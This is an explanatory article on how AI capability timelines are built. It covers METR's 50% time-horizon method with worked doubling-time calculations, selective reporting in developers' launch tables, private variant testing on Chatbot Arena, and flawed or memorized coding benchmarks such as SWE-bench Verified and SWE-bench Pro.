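# Measuring AI progress over time: model release histories and systematic benchmark surveys

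## What a capability timeline is and how a rate is read from it

A capability timeline is a plot or table that places AI models by date and by a measure of what they can do. People mostly use one to learn how quickly the best systems are improving. To make one, somebody picks a set of models, gives each a date and a score, and fits a line to the result. The slope of the line is the rate of progress.

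The best-known example comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure behind it, the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model would have a 50% chance of completing. METR estimates it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. The Indian Express reported in April 2026 that AI researchers and Wall Street investors were studying METR's chart for signs that the AI boom was tapering off or accelerating. A second example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score per model.

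### Where the points come from

Scores come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. SWE-bench Verified, for example, is a set of programming problems that a computer can mark, taken from large open-source projects such as matplotlib and django.

One way to collect scores is to compile a release history, a record of public models with their release dates and the scores developers reported at launch. Companies usually publish test results on the day they release a model, so a release history is easy to put together and covers many models, including some that nobody can run any more. It is poorly suited to a long trend line, though. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models master a new benchmark almost as soon as it appears, and researchers then replace it with a harder one whose scores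 can't be compared with the old ones.

The alternative is a systematic survey, in which one body runs a stated set of tests on many models under stated rules. METR's chart is a survey of this kind, and it can put a model from 2019 on the same axis as one from 2025. The drawback is incomplete coverage. According to METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a single evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, and readers should not treat the page as a complete record of the most capable models. Older models can also become unavailable. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. A survey is therefore better than a release history for measuring how far apart two models are, but worse for establishing which models existed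 and when.

The "stated rules" matter because a score depends on both the model and its configuration, which is everything else about the test run: reasoning effort, token budget (the amount of text the model may process or produce), tools, number of attempts and scoring rule. WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark, has an unusually tight configuration, allowing five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

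One part of the configuration is the harness, the software that gives a model tasks, tools and memory during a test. In January 2026, METR switched its evaluation software from Vivaria, an in-house system, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran OpenAI's o3 on the same tasks in both and reported a time horizon of 94 minutes in Vivaria and 78 minutes in Inspect (METR, 2026). Chance variation between runs can account for some of that gap, but METR also found that o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria across the tasks.

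Another hazard is saturation, which occurs when the best models score so high on a benchmark that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI explains that a very good model and an extremely good one both get 100%, just as a bad model and a dreadful one both get 0%. METR's January 2026 task set ran into this problem at the upper end within months. It contained no task longer than 30 hours, and in May METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable on that set.

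Selection bias is error caused by systematic differences between the cases observed and the cases the conclusion is about. In a note on the limits of its chart, METR (2026) gave an example from its own work. Benchmark makers mostly write tasks that models cannot do yet but may be able to do in a year or two. AI may become able to do these tasks sooner than software work in general, and a timeline built on them would then overstate the rate of progress.

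### The straight line and the doubling time

The simplest line has the equation

y = a + bt

where y is the score, t is the time since some starting date, a is the level at that date and b is the gain per unit of time. The usual way to choose a and b is least squares: take the pair of values that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) puts this line first among eight candidate curves, as the one with a constant rate of progress. On the ECI the slope comes out directly in points per year.

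Analysts plot the logarithm of time horizons because their growth looks multiplicative. Kwa and colleagues put GPT-2 (2019) at 2 seconds and o3 at 110 minutes, a ratio of 3,300. On an ordinary axis tall enough for o3, GPT-2 and everything near it would lie along the bottom, and a straight line through the points would describe almost nothing before the last few models. On a logarithmic axis, equal ratios take up equal distances, so the step from 1 minute to 2 minutes is as high as the step from 1 hour to 2 hours.

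Suppose the horizon h starts at h₀ and doubles every D days. Then

h = h₀ × 2^(t/D), and so log₂ h = log₂ h₀ + t/D.

Steady doubling appears as a straight line on a logarithmic axis. With y = log₂ h, the doubling time D is one divided by the slope. With natural logarithms, which Epoch AI uses, it is ln 2 divided by the slope. Whether the points fall on a straight line has to be checked against the data. For models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that steady doubling fitted much better than either a constant gain in minutes or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. The fit by Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240.

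For just two models no fitting is necessary:

doubling time = days elapsed / log₂(later value / earlier value)

The table below holds five models from METR's table of January 2026, with release dates from Epoch AI.

| Model | Release date | 50% time horizon, minutes (95% interval) | log₂ of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 (32–106) | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 (74–201) | 6.92 |
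| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 101 (58–170) | 6.66 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 (117–480) | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 (170–729) | 8.32 |

The first and last rows, both Anthropic models, are dated 24 February and 24 November 2025, which are 273 days apart. Over that time the horizon grew from 60 minutes to 320, a factor of 5.33. Since log₂ 5.33 is about 2.4, the horizon doubled about 2.4 times, or once every 113 days or so.

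That calculation leaves out the three models in between. Frontier timelines usually include only record-setters, models that scored higher than every model released before them. GPT-5 is a record-setter, but Claude Opus 4 is not because o3, released five weeks earlier, scored higher. A least-squares line through the four record-setters in the table has a slope of 0.0083 doublings a day, or a doubling time of about 120 days. The small difference from 113 days comes entirely from including o3 and GPT-5, and starting from a different model would change the result again.

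These figures predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its curve-fitting. METR (2026) reported that the fix lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. If Claude Opus 4.5's horizon had fallen by the full 20% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's had stayed the same, the two-point doubling time would be about 130 days instead of 113. METR has also published newer measurements than the January table, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), released on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported that METR had added much longer tasks for this round and, citing The Information, gave the doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

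A doubling time makes sense only for a quantity with a true zero, such as a duration in minutes. The ECI has no true zero, because Epoch AI set its scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and could have chosen other numbers without changing anything of substance. A model with an ECI of 260 would not be "twice as capable" as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the appropriate unit for the rate of progress on this kind of index is points per year.

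### Three questions for one chart

People use a capability timeline to answer three questions, often without separating them: how capable the best model is now (the height of the last point), how fast the best models are improving (the slope of the line), and whether that rate has changed (the difference between two slopes).

The height of a single point is less certain than it looks on the chart. Before the January revision, METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In METR's note on the method's limits, one of its main developers wrote that they had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5, and saw little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

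The slope is more certain than the individual points, for two reasons. First, the points share much of their error. If METR's tasks of a given length happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, which shifts the whole line upward but changes its slope little. Second, the data cover a wide range. From 2 seconds to 110 minutes is 11.7 doublings, so misjudging a model at one end by a factor of two changes the total by one doubling in nearly twelve. Over the nine months of the worked example, the same mistake would be one doubling in 2.4.

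The intervals in the table show how much this matters over a short period. Pairing the top of the range for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the bottom of the range for Claude Opus 4.5 gives a doubling time of about 400 days, while the opposite pairing gives about 60 days. Shared error makes both extremes unlikely, but a rate from two neighbouring models is still too uncertain to rely on.

A change of rate is even harder to establish than a single rate because it requires estimating two slopes. Suppose models are spread evenly over a period, each point has the same amount of independent error, and the period is cut in half. Each half has half the points over half the span, so the standard error of its least-squares slope is √8, or about 2.8, times that of the slope for the whole period. Subtracting one slope from the other multiplies the error by a further √2, which makes the change of rate four times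 as uncertain as the single rate over the whole period. This error shrinks only with the square root of the number of points, so estimating the change as precisely as the single rate would take sixteen times as many models over the same period.

Real timelines are nowhere near that. Kwa and colleagues expressed low confidence in their separate trend for 2024–2025 because it rested on only seven frontier models. Errors in task length also may not affect all models equally. METR had timed humans on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January set and relied on estimates for the rest. If those estimates are too long, they raise the horizons of the newest models, the only ones that pass such tasks, and the trend line bends upward at its recent end. METR acknowledges in its note on limits that such an error could lead it to misjudge the acceleration of 2025.

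More data of the right kind makes a change in rate easier to detect. In simulations, Epoch AI could reliably detect a doubling of the rate within two to three months, using a method that pools about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. The simulated history had one clean breakpoint, a date at which the trend changes, but real accelerations may be more gradual. Real data is also sparser in the early years. Epoch AI found that progress on the ECI rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward, but it urged caution with scores from before 2023, which strongly affect the earlier slope. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three. For the fourth, an index built on WeirdML V2, a single straight line fit best. That is weak evidence that the rate held steady, because the index had only about a year of data from before the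 arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

In its investigation of Anthropic, published in November 2026, METR also had to distinguish a faster rate of progress from a one-off jump followed by a return to the old rate. The two can look much alike until enough later models arrive. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi acknowledged that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step up at Claude Mythos and no other change of pace. The data points against that reading come from models Anthropic had not released.

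## Timelines built from developers' launch announcements

An analyst can build a timeline from developers' launch posts alone by plotting each model's reported benchmark score against its release date and connecting the points. More scores often appear in the system card, a longer document in which the developer describes how it tested the model and what risks it found.

Launch scores can also differ between a developer's announcement and news coverage of it. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, which covered the launch of OpenAI's flagship model in September 2026, lists 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of solving unfamiliar problems, and 57.7% on the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 99.9% and 57.9%. Engadget may have misread the table, or OpenAI may have changed it later. Either way, a timeline built from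 the article would have different points from one built from the post.

Before publishing a score, a developer chooses which benchmarks to show, which rival models to include, which settings to use, and which variant of its own model to test. Anyone who copies the score also adopts those choices. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) partly corrects for the choice of benchmarks by listing every benchmark in developers' headline tables and keeping those that at least two release reports cite. This rule removes benchmarks that only one company has a reason to report, but not those that make all the leading models look good.

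### The launch table for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's post for Astra ends with a 40-row table comparing it with five other models: OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol; Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5; and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gemini has scores in only eight rows.

Only seven rows have a score for all six models. Astra ranks first in four of them: Terminal-Bench 4.0, the coding benchmark DeepSWE v1.1, the science benchmark GPQA Diamond, and HealthBench Professional. Another 20 rows have scores for some of the rival models, and Astra leads in 17 of those and ties in one. The remaining 13 rows have no score for any other developer's model.

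So Astra wins more often where the comparison is incomplete. Selective reporting would produce that pattern, but so could chance, since only seven rows are complete. Some gaps also have another explanation. OpenAI left Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 out of three life-science benchmarks because those models refuse most of the questions, although it gives no reason for the missing Opus 5 and Gemini scores in the same rows. OpenAI also published five rows in which Astra trails a rival. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite score from an outside testing company, Astra ranks fourth of six.

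The missing score for GPT-5.6 Sol on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, is harder to explain than the other gaps. Astra scored 57.2% with tools, while the three Anthropic models scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. Among the 27 rows that include a rival, this is the only one in which OpenAI left out GPT-5.6 Sol, its own previous model, so the table doesn't show whether Astra improved on it.

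How fast progress seems also depends on which models are compared. The Next Web (2026) reported the launch mainly as a series of jumps from Sol to Astra, which are gains for one company. A timeline of record-setters needs the lead over the best rival, which is often much smaller. The table below shows both, calculated from OpenAI's figures.

| Benchmark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best rival | Gain over Sol | Lead over best rival |
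|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9 | 37.3 | 55.8 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 20.6 | 2.1 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 64.6 | 22.4 | 52.6 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 42.2 | 12.0 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2) | 97.6 | 83.0 | 87.8 (Claude Fable 5 and 5.1) | 14.6 | 9.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 96.0 | 94.6 | 95.3 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | 74.1 | 72.7 | 73.8 (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | 1.4 | 0.3 |
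| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.1.1 | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 (Claude Fable 5.1) | 0.3 | −4.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (with tools) | 57.2 | no score | 65.0 (Claude Fable 5.1) | unknown | −7.8 |

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the gain over Sol is ten times the lead over Fable 5.1. A timeline built only from OpenAI's posts would therefore show a much larger advance than one covering the whole field.

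The footnotes give the test settings. OpenAI states that each score is the maximum at any reasoning effort, so two neighbouring rows may come from different configurations of the same model. On FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough to merge, Astra received extra instructions resembling those in OpenAI's coding product, including one to avoid unnecessary test files. OpenAI says it did not optimise the instructions for the test. On ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for its two models and says this made little difference. The Claude scores on BenchCAD reflect three test changes described in Anthropic's system card, while those on OSWorld 2.0 follow the official settings, without Anthropic's changes.

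A limit in the test can matter more than any of these. On a set of browser vulnerabilities from June to August 2026, the table lists Astra at 39.0% and Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol repeatedly hit the benchmark's 300-turn cap, and it scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Using that score reduces Astra's advantage from a factor of seven to 3.4.

OpenAI ran ExploitBench and ExploitGym on a version of Astra without the public product's safeguards. The version that customers received in September refuses to write proof-of-concept exploits. Anthropic's column also mixes variants, because the Fable scores on ExploitGym and the screen-reading test ScreenSpot-Pro come from Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards. For those two tests, a point labeled "Fable 5, release date" would describe a different product.

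Outside tests of Astra gave mixed results. Artificial Analysis measured 60% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, slightly above OpenAI's own 57.9%. The two published ARC-AGI-3 scores differ much more. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's features and 62.7% with the standard harness of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test.

### How much selective reporting there is

Most research on selective reporting has to work around missing data, because outsiders cannot see the scores that a company decided not to publish. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) avoids this problem because the researchers could rerun the tests themselves. It covers embedding models, which convert text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. The researchers collected scores under many plausible prompts and checked where the officially reported score fell among them. For most models, it was above the median.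 Part of that gap may be legitimate, since a developer's intended prompt could be a good one. The paper also stresses that a developer can inflate a score without meaning to cheat, by reporting whichever prompt worked best during development.

The best available test of whether launch scores for large language models are inflated comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. It estimated the same models' abilities twice, once from nine benchmarks that developers are thought to optimise for and once from ten that they are not. Estimates from the first group were 0.12 units higher on the paper's scale, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is evidence against large, general inflation, but it is weaker evidence about any one company, because an average over many models can hide a big effect in a few, and 19 benchmarks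 is a small sample.

Correcting for the missing scores has not worked so far. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) applied a standard method from economics to results from Papers with Code, a public archive of benchmark scores. The method jointly estimates how well a model does and how likely its authors are to report the result. To separate the two, it needs a factor that affects reporting but not the score, such as a conference's page limit. The archive has no such factor, and eight of the 13 fits failed. The other five gave inconsistent directions for the bias. In one image-recognition comparison, researchers seemed to report when results were good, while in machine translation the pattern was reversed.

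*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) tested how much selective reporting could distort a ranking by taking known scores for 30 models and hiding three quarters of them. When scores were hidden at random, the resulting ranking differed from the full one by 3.7 places. The difference grew to 5.0 places when high scores were much more likely to be kept, and to 6.6 when low scores were favoured. A sparse table therefore produces a poor ranking even without selective reporting, and selection makes it considerably worse. The experiment could not determine how strongly real developers select the scores they report.

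Developers also disclose test conditions inconsistently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with a published reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. All three developers gave some of the recommended details, but many appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a fall from 58 to 40, over the past two releases, in the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose.

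Missing information about training makes trends harder to explain. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records for 62 models and found no estimate of training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) for 19 of the 27 closed models, including every closed model from 2026 in the sample. All 35 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had an estimate. Costa selected the models for the purpose, so the proportions do not describe the whole industry. Still, a curve of capability against compute drawn from these records would have a hardly random gap, since it would leave out most of the newest closed models.

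### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

A public leaderboard seems to avoid these problems because the developer does not run the test. The best known is Chatbot Arena, where a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The operator, Arena (formerly LMArena), then fits a Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that turns wins and losses into a rating for each AI model. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one model would beat the other.

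Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They found that a provider could enter several variants of an unreleased model under anonymous labels, receive their ratings privately and release only one, leaving the others and their ratings off the leaderboard. They traced 27 such variants to Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release and 10 to Google between January and March 2025, but found none from academic laboratories.

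The highest of several noisy ratings tends to overstate the quality of the model that earned it. To measure this effect on the real leaderboard, the researchers entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model from Cohere, where several of them work. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different candidate versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The paper acknowledges that Cohere competes on the leaderboard.

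LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed the size of the effect. It attributed the 17-point difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, since each had an error margin of around 20 points. In LMArena's own simulation, a provider who tested 50 variants gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the gain shrank as new votes came in. *The Leaderboard Illusion* had reported much larger gains from a simulation, but its figures were inconsistent, with about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from 10 in a summary box. LMArena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the result depended on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differed. It also argued that choosing a variant that really is better, rather than just lucky, is a proper use of a leaderboard.

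LMArena seems right about how much luck can add to a score, and the experiment with identical copies is consistent with its view. An 11-point bonus would often change the order of neighbouring models in the ranking, since four models were within 17 points of each other. Like any error that the leading models share, it would have little effect on the slope of a trend over several years unless private testing became more common. By May 2025, LMArena had counted more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with just over 400 public models.

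Neighbouring ranks are unreliable even without any private testing. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) examined the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models on fixed sets of questions. Of 394 claims that a model beat the one ranked just below it, 391 lacked statistical support even before accounting for hidden variants. For the other three, Yang and Chen examined how many hidden variants it would take to remove that support. The number depends on how similar the variants are, because near-copies give a developer fewer real chances at a lucky score. In the cases they worked through, 27 related variants had the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. Outsiders don't know how many variants a developer tested or how similar they were.

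The reply did not address the withheld ratings. LMArena had at first answered that it published only the score of the model a provider released. Simon Willison, a software developer and blogger, replied that this missed the main point. He argued that if vendors can test dozens of models and quietly withdraw the losers, the leaderboard rewards them for doing so, and the public loses useful information about how the other models performed.

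The two sides also disagreed about whether the policy was secret. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, which LMArena dates to March 2024, already described anonymous tests of unreleased models. But in its reply to the paper, LMArena promised that a future version would explicitly say that providers may test multiple variants. The existing policy had apparently not made it clear that providers could test many variants at once.

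Another weakness is that the rated version of a model may not be the released one. In April 2025 the leaderboard's operator said that Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised to please human voters, and that Meta should have made this clearer (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator then added the version that people could download. A timeline that used the first rating would have credited the downloadable version with the customised version's performance.

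Some of the rules have since changed. In September, LMArena (2025) updated its policy to openly allow providers to test multiple variants, to keep a public list of retired models, and to mark a rating as preliminary if the votes came from before the model's release, until enough new votes arrive. LMArena had originally promised the preliminary label only for providers that had tested more than ten variants in parallel. By April 2026, Arena (2026) also required providers to confirm in writing that any model listed before its public release was identical to the one they would release. But a provider can still withdraw an anonymous model before its rating settles, and Arena has published no cap on variants. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and for a cap, suggesting three variants at a time.

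### When developers drop a benchmark

A launch timeline also depends on developers continuing to report scores on the same test. For coding, that test was SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024 as a cleaned-up set of 500 problems. A model reads a description of a bug, changes the code and passes if hidden tests succeed. OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the test.

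The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the problems were responsible for the slow progress. It had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 problems (27.6% of the set) that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these problems. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for.

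The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones o3 struggled with, and not to the whole set. It corresponds to about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. A model that failed all of those and solved the rest would score 83.6%, less than three points above the record at the time. As models neared that ceiling, a chart of their scores would make progress in AI coding appear to have stalled.

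Memorization also raised scores, because the problems and their solutions are public and some were in models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem, and all three could reproduce original fixes or exact wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning recalled a parameter from the release notes of the Django web framework that the tests required but the problem description did not. Nobody knows how much memorization offset the effect of faulty tests, which lowered scores, from one model to the next.

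OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but by July it had withdrawn that advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. One review, by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). The other, in which five engineers reviewed each task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

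If the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken had been impossible to pass, no model could have scored above 65.9%. Models scored higher than that, so they must have passed many of these tasks. Loose tests that accept incomplete fixes explain some of the passes, as the engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. Other passes were on tasks with excessively strict tests or misleading descriptions, and some of these may have been good guesses. OpenAI had also found some memorised material in SWE-bench Pro in February, though less than in its predecessor.

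The two benchmarks give incompatible rates of progress, about one percentage point a month on SWE-bench Verified and about seven on SWE-bench Pro, so neither series can be used to extend the other. OpenAI's September table for Astra includes neither benchmark. Its main public coding tests are Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and FrontierCode, so a chart of OpenAI's launch scores for coding has to start again with those tests.

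Switching to an outside evaluator does not fully restore a consistent series of scores. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It runs 484 of the 500 problems, and its series has a break in February 2026 because it made a major upgrade to its harness that month.

### The case for launch data

Despite these problems, launch announcements are the fastest source of scores. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) puts the delay between a release and independent verification at weeks to months. It also describes most benchmark scores for leading models as self-reported, so an analyst who rejected all such scores would have few recent points left. Recent points matter most because people look there for a change of pace.

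Developers can also test systems that outsiders cannot. The public version of Astra refuses to write exploits, so without OpenAI's figures there would be little public evidence of how much better it became at the task. Outside evaluators can also measure models that a company uses internally before release, or never releases, only if the company grants access.

Developers also have the advantage of knowing their own models. An evaluator who followed the official 300-turn limit on the browser test would have recorded 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, underestimating it by half. OpenAI knew the cause and could explain it. But a company knows less about its rivals' models and has less reason to get the best from them, so expert testing can widen the gap in its own favour. Anthropic's and Google's models would need the same attention for the comparison to be fair.

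Outsiders have sometimes reproduced launch results under the same conditions. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (CAIS) set out to test models since GPT-4o on that benchmark. To check its setup, CAIS first reproduced the GPT-5.4 scores that OpenAI had reported, using OpenAI's own coding agent. This is only one model on one benchmark, and OpenAI later judged the benchmark unsound, but the result suggests that a launch score can accurately record how a model performed in a particular configuration.

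Launch data is well suited to dating when a model first reached a given score, such as 50% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Favourable settings do no harm for this purpose as long as the developer describes them. Estimating the rate of progress from the slope of a line also requires the settings to stay the same from one point to the next, and no developer has promised to keep them constant.

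## Surveys that run the same tasks on many models

Each developer chooses which tests to run on its own models, so a table of models and benchmarks compiled from launch announcements is mostly empty. If two models have no test in common, nobody can tell from the table which is better. Systematic surveys are meant to fill the empty cells by running the same tasks on many models.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), from the HELM project at Stanford University, covers 16 core tests, including question answering, summarising news and detecting toxic comments. On average, earlier work had tried 17.9% of these tests, or about three, on each of 30 prominent models, and some well-known models had no tests in common. The HELM team ran the models itself under standard conditions and raised the average to 96.0%.

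To measure a rate of progress, somebody has to keep running the same tests as new models come out, and the tests have to stay hard enough to distinguish the models. A full table of results from a single year isn't enough to calculate that rate.

Several organisations now run broad, ongoing surveys. Epoch AI runs some benchmarks itself and adds results published by other groups, so its table is broad but mixes results from different test configurations. Artificial Analysis runs the tests in its Intelligence Index itself and gives the index a new version number when it changes them. Scores within a version are comparable, but comparing across versions requires running the old models on the new tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, focuses on dangerous abilities such as hacking and tests some models before their release. It keeps many of its tasks private, which makes them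 harder to train on but also harder for others to check.

METR's survey is narrower than any of these, since it consists mostly of software tasks. But it reports results as a length of time instead of a percentage, and METR has published enough about the method for outsiders to examine it critically.

### How METR measures a time horizon

The task set that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks. The tasks come from three collections. SWAA has 66 very short items, some of which take a person only about a second. HCAST has 157 longer tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. RE-Bench has five problems in AI research engineering. METR includes the SWAA items to measure old models such as GPT-2, which can do almost nothing longer. In METR's note on the chart's limits, one of the main developers concedes that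 these items are of lower quality than some other easy benchmarks, but argues that this hardly affects the long-run slope.

To set each task's length, METR pays people with relevant expertise, whom it calls baseliners, to do the task and times them. If several succeed at the same task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who needed 2 hours and 8 hours, that gives 4 hours, while the ordinary average would give 5. If nobody has finished the task, a researcher estimates its length, sometimes with an expert's help.

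Models then attempt the same tasks, typically eight times each, and a scoring program marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, reports that the time a task takes humans strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. It suggests this is because AI agents struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step.

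To turn passes and failures into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 to 0 as tasks get longer. The probability that a model succeeds at a task of length t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each model. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks lengthen.

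For a task of length t and a model with horizon h, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1−p)), equal β(ln h − ln t), a straight line in ln t. Suppose a model passes seven of eight attempts at a one-hour task and two of eight at a 16-hour task. The log-odds are ln 7 = 1.95 for the short task and ln(1/3) = −1.10 for the long one, while ln t goes from 0 to 2.77. Then β = 3.05/2.77 = 1.10 and ln h = 1.95/1.10 = 1.77, which gives a horizon of about 5.9 hours. If the model had passed three of the eight attempts at the long task instead of two, the horizon would be 9.0 hours.

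With 228 tasks the curve can't go through every point, so METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 similar tasks counts as four tasks.

The same curve gives the horizon for any other success rate. For 80% the formula is

80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

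In the example above, that comes to about 1 hour 40 minutes. The two horizons are far apart when the curve is flat. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. According to METR's note, a model that improves on tasks it passes only 20% of the time can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

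The last step is the confidence interval, which METR calculates by bootstrapping. The software draws a random sample of task families, with repeats allowed, then a sample of tasks within those families, then a sample of attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve again and records the horizon. After many rounds, the interval is the middle 95% of the recorded horizons. Reproducing the whole analysis takes roughly 300,000 curve fits, most of them for the interval. The interval accounts for uncertainty from the choice of tasks but not for errors in the task lengths, because every round uses the same lengths.

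A time horizon measures how much human labour a model can replace at a 50% success rate, not how long the model can work on its own. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do. The measure also doesn't show what a manager can safely delegate, since some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty, but its whole set has only 228 tasks.

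### Two revisions in early 2026

Kwa and colleagues used about 170 tasks in their March 2025 paper. By the end of that year, the set was running short of tasks that the best models failed. The January 2026 revision, Time Horizon 1.1, added 58 tasks and, METR reports, raised the number of tasks that were eight hours or longer from 14 to 31.

The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most precision. The top of its interval was 4.2 times the central estimate on the old task set and 2.3 times on the new one. The central estimate rose by about a tenth. METR attributes most of the changes between the two versions to the new tasks and to random variation between runs, and only a small part to the switch in evaluation software.

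In March 2026, METR corrected how it fitted the curve. Its software had been subtracting a penalty, the square of β, from the quantity it was maximising. Statisticians often use such penalties to prevent extreme estimates, but this one pulled every β towards zero and made all the curves slightly too flat. METR found that this had made the estimated horizons too long for strong models and too short for weak ones. Strong models' horizons lie beyond most of the tasks, and a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%.

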